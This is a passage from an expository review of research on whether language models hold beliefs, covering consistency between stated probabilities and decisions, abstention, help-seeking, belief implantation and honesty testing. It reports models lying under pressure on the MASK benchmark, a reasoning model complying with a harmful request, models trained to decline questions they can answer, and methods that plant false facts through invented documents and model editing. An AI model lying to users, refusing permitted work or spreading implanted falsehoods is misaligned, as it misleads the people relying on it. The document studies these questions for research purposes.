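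### One belief behind sixteen outputs

A single stated probability may be a poor measure of a belief that a model does have, just as one missed service is a poor measure of someone's view of religion. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder looked for a latent belief, a single unobserved number that would explain many of a model's outputs.

The study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and predicted which of two groups would score higher on average.

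Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one as a choice of five ranges, and one in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for decisions at four probability thresholds, each framed in three ways that should lead to the same choice. At the 20% threshold, the first framing told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%. The second offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 if he was not. The third stated that missing an ill patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one.

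If z is the latent belief, a number between 0 and 1, the chance that the model says yes to a given decision follows

log-odds of yes = a + b × log-odds of z

where the log-odds are the natural log of the odds, and a and b are constants estimated for each decision. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when the log-odds of z equal -a/b, which sets its threshold. When b is 1, this is the Rasch model from the discussion of LaPiere's hotels, with a belief in place of an attitude. A larger b means a sharper switch from no to yes. With a threshold of 20% and two invented values of b, the formula gives these chances of a yes:

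| Latent belief (z) | b = 0.5 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 4% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 57% | 90% |
| 50% | 67% | 99.6% |

Weak models' behavior was closer to the middle column, and strong models' behavior was closer to the right-hand column. The numerical probability a model states also varies between conversations, and the formula for it assumes that its average is z.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from most of the cases and tested the predictions on the rest. They inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports. For pairs of cases with different outputs, they counted how often the predictions put the two in the right order. Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% correctly and accounted for 60% to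 90% of the variation in outputs. Weak models scored much lower. Using two latent numbers per case instead of one, or a more flexible formula, made almost no difference.

The predictions also worked in unfamiliar conditions for the strongest models. For example, constants estimated from the kidney disease and Werewolf tasks could predict decisions about social science experiments, even in a framing not used in the estimates. Weak models' decisions were much harder to predict this way.

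With the best models, one prompt is nearly as good as 16 for finding out what the model expects. In predicting these models' decisions, the probability they stated as a number had, by itself, over 90% of the above-chance performance of all the other outputs together. For example, if the other outputs together put 90% of pairs in the right order, the stated number would put at least 86% in the right order. The stated number predicted weak models' decisions much less well.

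Framing also affected weak models, which often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. This need not be a mistake, since a person who dislikes risk might do the same. Their decisions still tracked a common quantity under both framings, much as two teachers can rank essays in the same order although one gives lower marks. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief that do not correspond neatly to probabilities. The strongest models showed almost no framing effects and came closest to following the thresholds in their instructions.

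A model can also reach different conclusions about the same case. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without stating a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A decision was also easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning as the decision. A model's belief about a patient thus seems to come partly from its training and the patient's record, and partly from what it happens to write in that conversation.

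Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best predict its actions, assuming it is rational. For them, this consistency is good evidence that strong models have beliefs. But the prompts made consistency easier. All of them asked the model to reason before answering, and 12 of the 13 decisions in each domain supplied the numbers needed to work out a threshold. A strong model could write down an estimate and compare it with that threshold. The results show that strong models reach similar estimates in separate conversations and apply the rule correctly. They provide less evidence about decisions without those numbers, since each domain included only one.

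### Earlier mismatches

A year earlier, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, had found much less consistency. They asked seven models how likely various future events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they gave each model an imaginary $100 to bet against the site's estimate. If a model gives an event a 40% chance and the site's estimate is 25%, it should bet that the event will happen. Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet on the other side. Both had chosen the right side of a simpler bet on a fair coin, so they could do the basic calculation.

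Part of the mismatch may be reasonable. The models saw the market's estimate only when they placed the bet, and a forecaster who learns that other people think an event is unlikely may lower her own estimate. But this explains a smaller bet better than a bet on the other side. Each model also usually chose the same side under two different instructions about what to maximise, so the bets were not random.

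In another of Pal and colleagues' experiments, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. Most searched somewhat more often when they had little confidence in their answer, but some models' searching was almost unrelated to their confidence. In a third experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong. The models sometimes gave up answers they were confident about and defended ones they had little confidence in.

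*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) used the trust game, in which one player receives $10 and chooses how much to send to another. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers asked three models how traits such as age, education and openness would affect the amount people sent, then had the models play the game as 50 invented characters. For each trait, they compared the predicted order of the groups, ranked by amount sent, with the order in the game, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When the models predicted dollar amounts, the correlation for the typical trait was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three predicted the effect of openness correctly and got education wrong.

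These correlations are rough because some traits had very few values. Citizenship had two, so its correlation could only be 1 or -1. Unlike the kidney study, the trust game study compares a model's belief about how graduates behave with its performance as an invented graduate. The model can misjudge how that performance will come across without being wrong about graduates.

Capability probably explains part of the difference between these studies and Smolin and Wilder's. The 2025 studies used older models, and when Smolin and Wilder gave the same prompts to nine models, predictability rose roughly in line with general capability. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, consistency correlated with task accuracy at 0.51 on average, though across only seven models. It correlated at just 0.17 with calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, one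 of the strongest models tested, was sometimes less consistent than much smaller ones. The tasks also differed, since a prompt that says "screen if the risk is at least 20%" leaves less to work out than a market in which the model must compare its own view with a price. Giving the newest models Pal and colleagues' bets would help separate the two explanations.

### Declining to answer

People reveal doubts by what they avoid, and a model can avoid a question by declining to answer it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether confidence determines when a model declines in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers numbered 1 to 4. A model answers by computing a probability for each number. The researchers adjusted these probabilities to match how often the model was right on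 other questions, then used the adjusted probability of the chosen answer to measure internal confidence. They also asked the models to rate their confidence in words.

The researchers then gave the models the same questions with a fifth option, to decline to answer. GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time. The model's earlier internal confidence predicted which questions it would skip, and this confidence had an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other measure they tested. GPT-4o was as likely to skip a question as to answer it when its confidence was about 77%.

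Confidence could accompany the decision to answer without causing it, so Kumaran and colleagues also altered confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's internal activity over 25 questions on which it was confident, and subtracted the average over 25 on which it was not. They added this difference to the model's activity on new questions, or subtracted it. The model skipped 66.5% of questions when they subtracted the difference at full strength, and 7.0% when they added it at full strength. The extra answers were less accurate, as one would expect, and accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% to 54%.

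This experiment shows that the altered activity affects the decision, but that activity may not represent confidence alone. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by comparing the model's probability for its best answer with its probability for skipping. The difference in activity between the sets may therefore partly reflect the model's inclination to skip, in which case adding that difference would reduce skipping even if confidence stayed the same. The first result avoids this problem because the researchers measured confidence before the model had the option to skip, but it is only a correlation. Together, the two results make a good case that confidence helps drive the decision.

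The models' stated confidence predicted whether they were right less accurately than their internal confidence did. But in all four models, combining stated confidence with internal confidence predicted which questions they would skip better than internal confidence alone.

Other models hardly ever skip. Kumaran and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 70B because it skipped only 4% of questions, and Gemma rarely did so under explicit confidence thresholds until they reworded the instructions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered ten models one point for a correct answer, nothing for skipping and a penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is L points, answering pays only when

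confidence is at least L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, with 10 it is 91%, and with 100 it is 99%. The models should have become more cautious as the penalty grew, but they kept answering almost every question. On a set of extremely hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, their decisions were consistent with their stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

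Wang and colleagues then applied the formula to each model's stated confidence to make its decisions for it. This improved every model's score, so the stated confidence was useful. But all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a model would have earned by skipping every question. The models' stated confidence on these questions was far too high, so the problem was partly in what they said as well as in how they acted on it.

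These results are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, because confidence can determine which questions a model skips even if the penalty barely changes how many it skips.

### Asking for help at a certain loss

A penalty for wrong answers matters only if the model might be wrong. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, November 2026) presents a choice in which the right decision does not depend on confidence. For each of 2,291 multiple-choice questions, seven small open models with their reasoning mode switched off could answer themselves or consult an expert. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point, and a wrong one earned nothing. Consulting the expert meant losing up to 1.5 points for the wait, sometimes plus a further fee.

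At the highest penalty for waiting, a model that asks the expert scores at most -0.5 points, even if the expert answers correctly, while a model that answers alone scores at least 0, so it should never ask. Yet the seven models asked at rates from 21% to 94%. Introducing a penalty of 0.1 points made four of them ask 12 to 14 percentage points more often than they did with no penalty.

All seven models asked for help more often on questions where they had less confidence, but the expert's stated accuracy had little effect on how often they asked. When help was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased the request rate by at least 42 percentage points, but the actual change was between -4 and +6 points.

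No belief about the question can justify giving up more points for an answer than it could earn. Yet the models did seem to respond to points. In a separate exercise without trivia questions, all seven picked the option with the higher expected score 83% to 99.7% of the time when the prompt supplied both scores. When they had to work out the scores from the accuracy figures and the points deducted, they picked it only 59% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the same option. Combining the numbers into a decision without room to reason was evidently hard for them.

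Arithmetic does not fully explain the models' decisions. Five of the seven models asked for help more often, by up to 23 percentage points, when told that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, although this added no delay. The models seem to have reacted to words about waiting and experts, somewhat as Rozin's participants reacted to the word "poison" on a label that said "not poison".

You and colleagues also compared 46 models from nine developers, with different numbers of questions and ways of recording the choice. At the highest penalty for waiting, 28 clearly asked for help more than 5% of the time and 16 clearly did so more than half the time, so the fault is common but not universal. Fine-tuning three of the small models reduced the points they lost through bad choices by 59% to 87% on new questions, but made them more likely to choose differently between offers with the same expected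 score.

In a further experiment, You and colleagues replaced the models' choices with a simple rule that compared expected scores, which gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. The rule worked just as well with a model's average accuracy as with its confidence in each answer, so the gain came from comparing expected scores properly and is little evidence of how good the models' confidence was.

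The models in Wang and colleagues' study answered when they should have declined to, and the small models asked for help when they should have answered. In both studies the decisions responded too little to the stakes. An observer who inferred the models' beliefs from those decisions would be mistaken. If he saw a model give up 1.5 points for help, he might conclude that it had no idea of the answer, when it would have asked nearly as often about a question that was easy for it.

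### Longer tasks

Most of these tests consist of one question with a few possible answers. On his blog, Wilder describes models as having beliefs, at least for simple tasks like these, and calls for more complicated settings that would test the idea harder. In a longer task, a model must keep track of a situation that its own actions change. When Mannekote and colleagues had models forecast their own moves over several rounds of the trust game, the forecasts tended to be less accurate for later rounds.

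Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, followed an open model, gpt-oss-20b, through 200 attempts to cross a small maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before the model began to reason, probes of its internal activity could detect whether it had the key and whether the door was open, with 100% accuracy on situations not used to train them. Yet the model often made bad moves. In three cases the researchers examined, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall.

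Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to what it should have done, judging by its internal activity. The probes then recovered its position less accurately, so the improvement did not depend on a more accurate representation of the maze. But to judge whether a move fitted the model's beliefs, Okcu and colleagues also had to estimate which positions it valued. After reasoning, these estimates predicted only 45% of its moves on new cases, with four moves to choose from. Some of the apparent gap between belief and action may therefore come from misjudging what the model valued, just as an observer may misjudge what the walker with the umbrella wants.

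Even the maze is simple compared with the work people give to models. At each step the model saw the whole maze, had four possible moves and didn't need to remember anything. A model that spends hours repairing a company's software relies on thousands of assumptions, most of which no one has asked it about, and it can act on them in many ways. Its doubts might show in which files it checks first, what it mentions in its summary or whether it makes a copy before deleting something. Researchers could ask such a model how likely a backup is to work, then see whether it tests the backup before wiping the original.

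## False facts and self-images trained into language models

In the studies of bets, diagnoses and mazes, nobody knew beforehand what the models believed, so researchers mostly checked whether a model's outputs agreed with one another. A more direct approach is to choose a false claim, try to make a model believe it, and see which tests detect the change. Researchers don't know whether they succeeded, but they can compare the changed model with the original and with a copy told to pretend to believe the claim. A test that gives the same result for the changed model and the pretending copy is a poor test of belief.

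### Three ways to plant a fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to plant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They sorted the facts by how hard they expected each one would be to plant.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
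| Event before the cutoff | 5 | In 2022 Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

For each fact they wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true. In the Kansas account, for example, high turnout in rural counties outweighed the suburban vote. They then tried three methods:

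- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Direct editing.** A program altered the part of the model that links one idea to another, such as cake baking to 350°F, so that it linked to 450°F instead.
- **Invented documents.** A model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other texts that took the false fact for granted. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact.

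Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. To measure it, they tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks and stood by it when challenged, and whether the model's internal activity resembled its activity for true statements.

### From an oven to a bakery's budget

One of the egregious false facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. It is fairly easy to train a model to answer "450". Models trained only on rewordings of a false account did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions a few steps removed from the fact. Giving the trained answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that a model holds the belief deeply.

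Slocum and colleagues also set tasks that depended on the false fact without mentioning it. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, make a web page with a sample recipe, and answer questions about temperature safety rules in commercial kitchens. The question least directly related to the fact was how much a bakery should budget for maintaining its equipment. Hotter ovens presumably wear out sooner, so a model that believes the 450°F figure should suggest a larger budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

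Models usually used the false fact in these tasks if they had learned it from documents or had it in their prompt, though less reliably when the fact was egregiously false. Directly edited models seldom used it. Some false facts affected answers on other subjects. For example, a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models trained on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

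These results make it unlikely that the document-trained models were just repeating a phrase. But they don't show whether the models believed the fact or were only obeying, because a model given the fact in its prompt did about as well.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports less carry-over. Training on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed the attitudes models expressed when researchers asked directly about those topics. It did not change their behaviour in later tasks or their answers to loosely related questions. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect models' behaviour in a later task that tested for gender bias.

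The umbrella problem may explain part of the difference. A model trying to write an accurate recipe needs only to believe that 450°F is right to include it, but a model that has learned something unpleasant about factory farming has no reason to change a dinner menu unless it also gives weight to how animals live.

### Holding on under challenge

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would keep affirming the planted facts under scrutiny. They told each model that its makers had just fine-tuned it on something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked models to find the errors in a text containing the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

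Kansas voters actually rejected the amendment, with 59% against. Even after the warning about its training, the document-trained model said the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. After the same warning, the model with the false account in its prompt said voters had rejected it. When a second model argued with them, the document-trained model explained away every objection, while the prompted one apologised and conceded that its story didn't make sense.

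More generally, document-trained models mostly kept their planted facts, except for some of the egregious ones, while prompted models often abandoned theirs. Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers planted six facts in Qwen3 32B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words). It switched between the planted fact and the true one partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one answer, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

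Resistance to challenge is an imperfect sign of belief, because a reasonable believer gives way to good evidence. When a simulated web search returned the true account, document-trained models often dropped the false fact. But a search that returned the false account swayed the original model about as easily. Giving way to a search result is therefore weak evidence of how deeply a model held the fact. It is more informative when a model gives way after simply being asked to think again, since that request contains no new information about the fact.

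### Where the tests disagree

Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational pull between them to a quarter under Newton's law, but to an eighth under the planted inverse-cube law. A model trained on documents about the false law used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the same law, it correctly identified the law as false.

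Taken alone, the model's answers to the physics problems would suggest that it believed the inverse-cube law, while its criticism would suggest that it didn't. The request to criticise hints that something in the text is wrong, but the same hint rarely led models to reject the more plausible planted facts. Training had evidently added the false law without erasing the true one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would recognise the pattern from David Lewis's contradictory beliefs about Nassau Street. Schwitzgebel would probably call it an in-between case and describe which requests bring out which law.

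Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on models' internal activity for ordinary true and false statements. It classified most of the planted facts as true and the real facts they had replaced as false. It did this both for models trained on documents and for models that had the fact only in their prompt, even though the prompted models often gave the fact up as soon as someone questioned it. The probe may detect what a model currently treats as true, whether or not the model would defend it.

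A stricter version of the test let the probe learn what planted falsehoods look like. The researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods. Among those planted with documents, however, it still classified as true all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

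The model may still have believed the other facts, even though the probe caught them. The invented documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal or unusual a claim looked. A person might likewise remember being surprised by a fact and still believe it.

How likely the model found a claim before training largely determined how well training instilled it. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to the false answers in a multiple-choice test accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts. The model's stated ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted the results less well than these probabilities did.

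### Ruling out pretence

A model can also act on a claim because it is pretending to believe it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports a test of this using four measures of belief from earlier research. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 48% and 78% on these measures after being fine-tuned on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey spoiling. The original model scored 100% on all four when told to pretend to believe the claim. A model following that instruction plainly doesn't believe the claim, so the measures could not distinguish believing from pretending.

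Slocum and colleagues ran a similar check with their own tests. The model they told to pretend did well on direct questions but badly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, while document-trained models mostly kept their answers. By contrast, the pretending model in the forum post still scored close to 100% under two such challenges. How consistently a model keeps pretending probably depends on how the instructions are worded.

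Both groups also tried making the false claim dangerous. The forum post's author planted the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, then posed as a user about to drink it undiluted. A model that is only pretending to believe the claim should stop when someone is about to get hurt, since only a model that believes it would see no danger. The author predicted that only the fine-tuned model would keep endorsing the bleach, but the results did not match. A commenter suspected that this model had never learned the claim properly. The method worked better for Slocum and colleagues. When a wrong answer would cause harm, their pretending model was much less likely than the document-trained ones to stick to the subtle falsehoods and the false events from before the cutoff.

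Even so, some models keep playing a role even when doing so would cause harm. The post describes R1, a reasoning model, complying with a harmful request while acknowledging in its reasoning that the situation was fictional.

Whether a model absorbed a false claim depended more on what it did with the text in training than on whether the text looked trustworthy. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every invented document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the models' belief only in the egregious false facts. When asked, the models readily recognised that such documents were false, but they absorbed the contents anyway. The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that a false claim was true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted the claim, so it had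 apparently learned only to play a part.

### False facts in the prompt

Retraining a model for every false fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever appeared in a marked slot in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts, had models write documents about them, and fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on each document with the relevant fact in the slot. They then tested the model by filling the slot with facts it had never seen.

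An answer counted as a sign of belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. It sometimes went along with a false fact, but almost always cited the prompt as the source. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, so each tenfold increase in facts added about ten percentage points.

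The model came close to models trained on documents about that one fact, both on questions about consequences and on rough estimates. When told that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates, it worked out that the company was 28 years old in 2023 and wrote that it remembered the date.

However, the model retracted its claims under challenge more often than models trained on documents about the false fact, especially when the fact was egregious or concerned events after the cutoff. After the model stated the false fact, the researchers asked whether it was sure, since reliable sources disagreed. They then said they had checked authoritative references and told it to correct itself. The model sometimes kept to its claim, as it did with a false founding date for Netflix.

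The likely reason is that a model trained on 10,000 documents about one fact has learned many supporting details, which it can cite in an argument. A model given the fact in a single sentence of its prompt has to make up its support during the conversation, and the user's objection is about as credible as that sentence. If the fact is egregiously false, everything else the model has learned supports the objection, whereas if the fact concerns a recent event, the model has learned nothing else about it.

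A model can mention the prompt as its source for a fact and still believe the fact, just as a student who says that class starts at two "according to the timetable" still believes that it does. For an event after the model's cutoff, the prompt is its only source, so naming it is reasonable. A larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, acted on the false facts about 90% of the time after similar training, but did so without mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time. This could mean that it believed the facts less than the small model did, or just that it was more likely to state its source.

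Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the small model for acting on false facts without mentioning the prompt. Its scores rose, and on some tests it nearly matched the models trained on one fact. But the researchers were rewarding the same behaviour they used to measure belief. The model could have earned the reward by learning not to mention its source, which they say makes the scores harder to trust.

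They therefore looked for doubt inside the model, using a tool that translates its internal activity into the words it points towards. When the original model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often. In the trained model, both before and after the extra reward, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts. This is some evidence that the model was not privately rejecting what it said. But the training may also have weakened this signal somewhat, because such words became less common even for false statements outside the marked slot.

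Training on documents about a single fact also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river. Training with the marked slot preserved most of this ability. Some of the apparent depth of facts planted with documents could therefore come from the model becoming more credulous in general.

### Reactions written from a belief about the self

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to instil beliefs about the self, rather than about the world as in the oven temperature example, without stating them. They drew on the theory of Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist who developed cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate reactions, what they notice, how they cope and how they explain events.

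Wu and colleagues collected 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, and paired them with questions like "What went through your mind?" A model wrote brief replies from six points of view: worthless, unlovable and incapable, and their opposites, worthy, lovable and capable. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. The researchers then fine-tuned ten open models, each time on about 343 replies from a single point of view.

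The results were tested with a questionnaire written by clinicians, which had 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one for each belief. A model's choice was the reply to which it assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length. Five parts of the questionnaire covered things the training had not: general statements about oneself, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. On these parts, models chose the relevant belief 16.7% of the time before training, the average for six options, and between 31% and 41% of the time afterwards, depending on the model.

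Several controls rule out simpler explanations:

- Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations did not produce the shift.
- None of the questionnaire's replies appeared word for word in the training text. Even in the third of questions where the right reply resembled that text least, the shift was 15 points in the model tested.
- The half of the training replies that gave the belief away least still produced a shift of 17 points, compared with 22 for the more obvious half.
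- A general turn towards gloom or cheerfulness was not enough. When a model chose a reply with the right tone, it picked the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% if it had been choosing among the three at random.

The exception was "unlovable", where training raised the choice of "worthless" replies even more than the choice of "unlovable" ones. Clinicians who sorted the replies without seeing the answers also confused these two beliefs more often than any other pair of negative beliefs.

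Wu and colleagues then gave the models 817 multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an added option. The table shows the average probability that the "incapable" and "capable" versions each gave to "I don't know", counting only questions that both had answered correctly without that option.

| Model | Trained as incapable | Trained as capable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first run | 9.8% | 3.1% | 3.2 |
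| Llama 3.1 8B, second run | 12.1% | 4.4% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, third run | 12.9% | 3.7% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 |

The "incapable" versions were about three to six times as likely to decline questions they could answer. Without the option to decline, the two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly, so the training had not made one less knowledgeable than the other. Both versions were trained, so part of the gap in declining may come from the "capable" versions becoming less likely to decline than the original model.

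The researchers had predicted this effect. They had also correctly predicted that models trained on the belief that they were worthless would be less likely to state a need of their own. Other predictions failed. Models trained on the negative beliefs accepted unfair divisions less often, rather than more often, than models trained on the opposite beliefs, and training models on the belief that they were unlovable had no clear effect on their behaviour.

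### A belief or a manner of speaking

Wu and colleagues use "belief" for a pattern of responses that behaves the way Beck's theory says a belief does, and they make no claim about experience. A trained habit of speech could explain much of what they found, without belief even in this limited sense.

The most awkward result for them comes from a further check, in which they measured how probable each questionnaire reply was after the bare request "Say something" and subtracted this from its probability after the actual question. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone. Training had therefore mostly made the model more likely to produce that kind of sentence whatever the question. A strong belief about oneself could have this effect, since a person convinced that he is useless may bring it up everywhere, but so could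 a habit of talking that way.

It is also doubtful how much the change concerned the models' views of themselves in particular. For each way of presenting the training sentences, the models' judgments of themselves and of Jordan, a person who never appeared in training, shifted by similar amounts. A person can think himself incapable without thinking the same of someone else.

The refusals to answer are better evidence that the training changed more than style. The training replies contained no quiz questions like these, and "I don't know" occurred in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies and 5 of the "worthless" ones. In Qwen3 8B, training on "incapable" rather than "capable" replies raised the rate of "I don't know" by 15.8 percentage points, while training on "worthless" rather than "worthy" replies raised it by 0.8. A gloomy tone alone would not explain that difference. In Gemma, however,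 the increases were 11.9 and 7.4 points, so much of the effect there may come from gloom.

A model playing an incapable character might also refuse questions. Wu and colleagues reproduced most of the effects on behaviour by describing the belief in the prompt instead of training it. However, the trained models kept between 44% and 88% of their shift in behaviour when the prompt told them to act as an ordinary assistant or gave them no role. This is evidence against the models playing a role only while instructed to, but they could still be playing a character that training has made the default.

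Wu and colleagues did not test responses to contrary evidence, so challenging their models as Slocum and colleagues did would help here. Researchers could show the "incapable" model that it had answered the last fifty questions correctly and see whether it began to answer more. If it did, its refusals would probably depend on something like an estimate of its own ability, since a fixed habit of hesitating would be less likely to change.

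Asking the models how confident they were would not have shown which one would decline to answer more often. In the first run with Llama, the "worthless" training lowered the model's stated confidence by 2.4 points on a nine-point scale compared with the "worthy" training, and the "incapable" training lowered it by 2.3 points compared with the "capable" training. Yet the "incapable" training increased "I don't know" answers by 6.8 percentage points, while the "worthless" training increased them by only 2.7.

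## What language models say about their own behaviour

The stated confidence of the models in Wu and colleagues' study did not show which models would decline more questions. Speakers can give misleading reports like this knowingly or out of ignorance. Some of the Trump voters who picked the emptier photograph surely knew that it showed fewer people. Many of the professors who claimed to answer every student email, but missed some of the test emails, had probably never kept count.

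Researchers have tested whether language models say things they know are false, and whether they know how they behave. To test the first, researchers compare what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing in the prompt favours a false answer. To test the second, they need a record of the model's behaviour.

### Under pressure and when asked neutrally

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, collected 1,500 test cases, most about a checkable fact, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where saying something false would be useful, such as writing a press statement. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief.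 If the statement under pressure contradicts that belief, it counts as a lie. Another model extracts the claims from the answers, and its results agreed with human labels 86% of the time in a check of 150 cases.

*The MASK Benchmark* measures honesty separately from accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong poverty rate when asked neutrally and when under pressure is inaccurate but honest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (a correlation of -0.60). In a forum post with the same title, the researchers said they were confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but were not confident that it declines.

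In early 2025, Ren and colleagues listed lying rates of 27% to 63% for ten models. Some newer models lie much less often. The usual score is the percentage of cases without a lie. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card from April 2026, gives scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished cases, scores range from about 42% to 96%.

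The improvement is uneven. The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that most of seven newer models still fit the old trend, while two were far more honest than the trend predicts. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's scores fell with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, then recovered with Mythos Preview. Ren and colleagues suspected that a model's honesty depends mostly on choices its developers make in later training, and the newer scores fit that explanation.

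Evasive answers count as no lie, and so do cases in which the model's neutral answers disagree. Scale Labs reports that these make up about 25% to 35% of cases. A model could therefore score 95% while stating its belief in only 65% of cases, if it evaded the question or had no clear belief in another 30%.

It is also debatable how many of the false statements are lies. A lie requires an intention to mislead, and Ren and colleagues built that intention into the scenarios but did not check for it in each answer. Some prompts, including about half of those on disinformation, contain a direct request to take the false position. A model that complies may be more like a speechwriter than a liar. This matters less for finding out what a model believes. An answer that stays the same across several neutral questions is better evidence of that than a statement the model made on instruction, whether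 or not the statement was a lie.

### Predicting one's own conduct

Asking a neutral question does not help if the model lacks the information to answer it, and models may have much less information about themselves than about poverty rates. In Smolin and Wilder's study, strong models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions well, but those probabilities were about patients, games and experiments, not the models' own habits.

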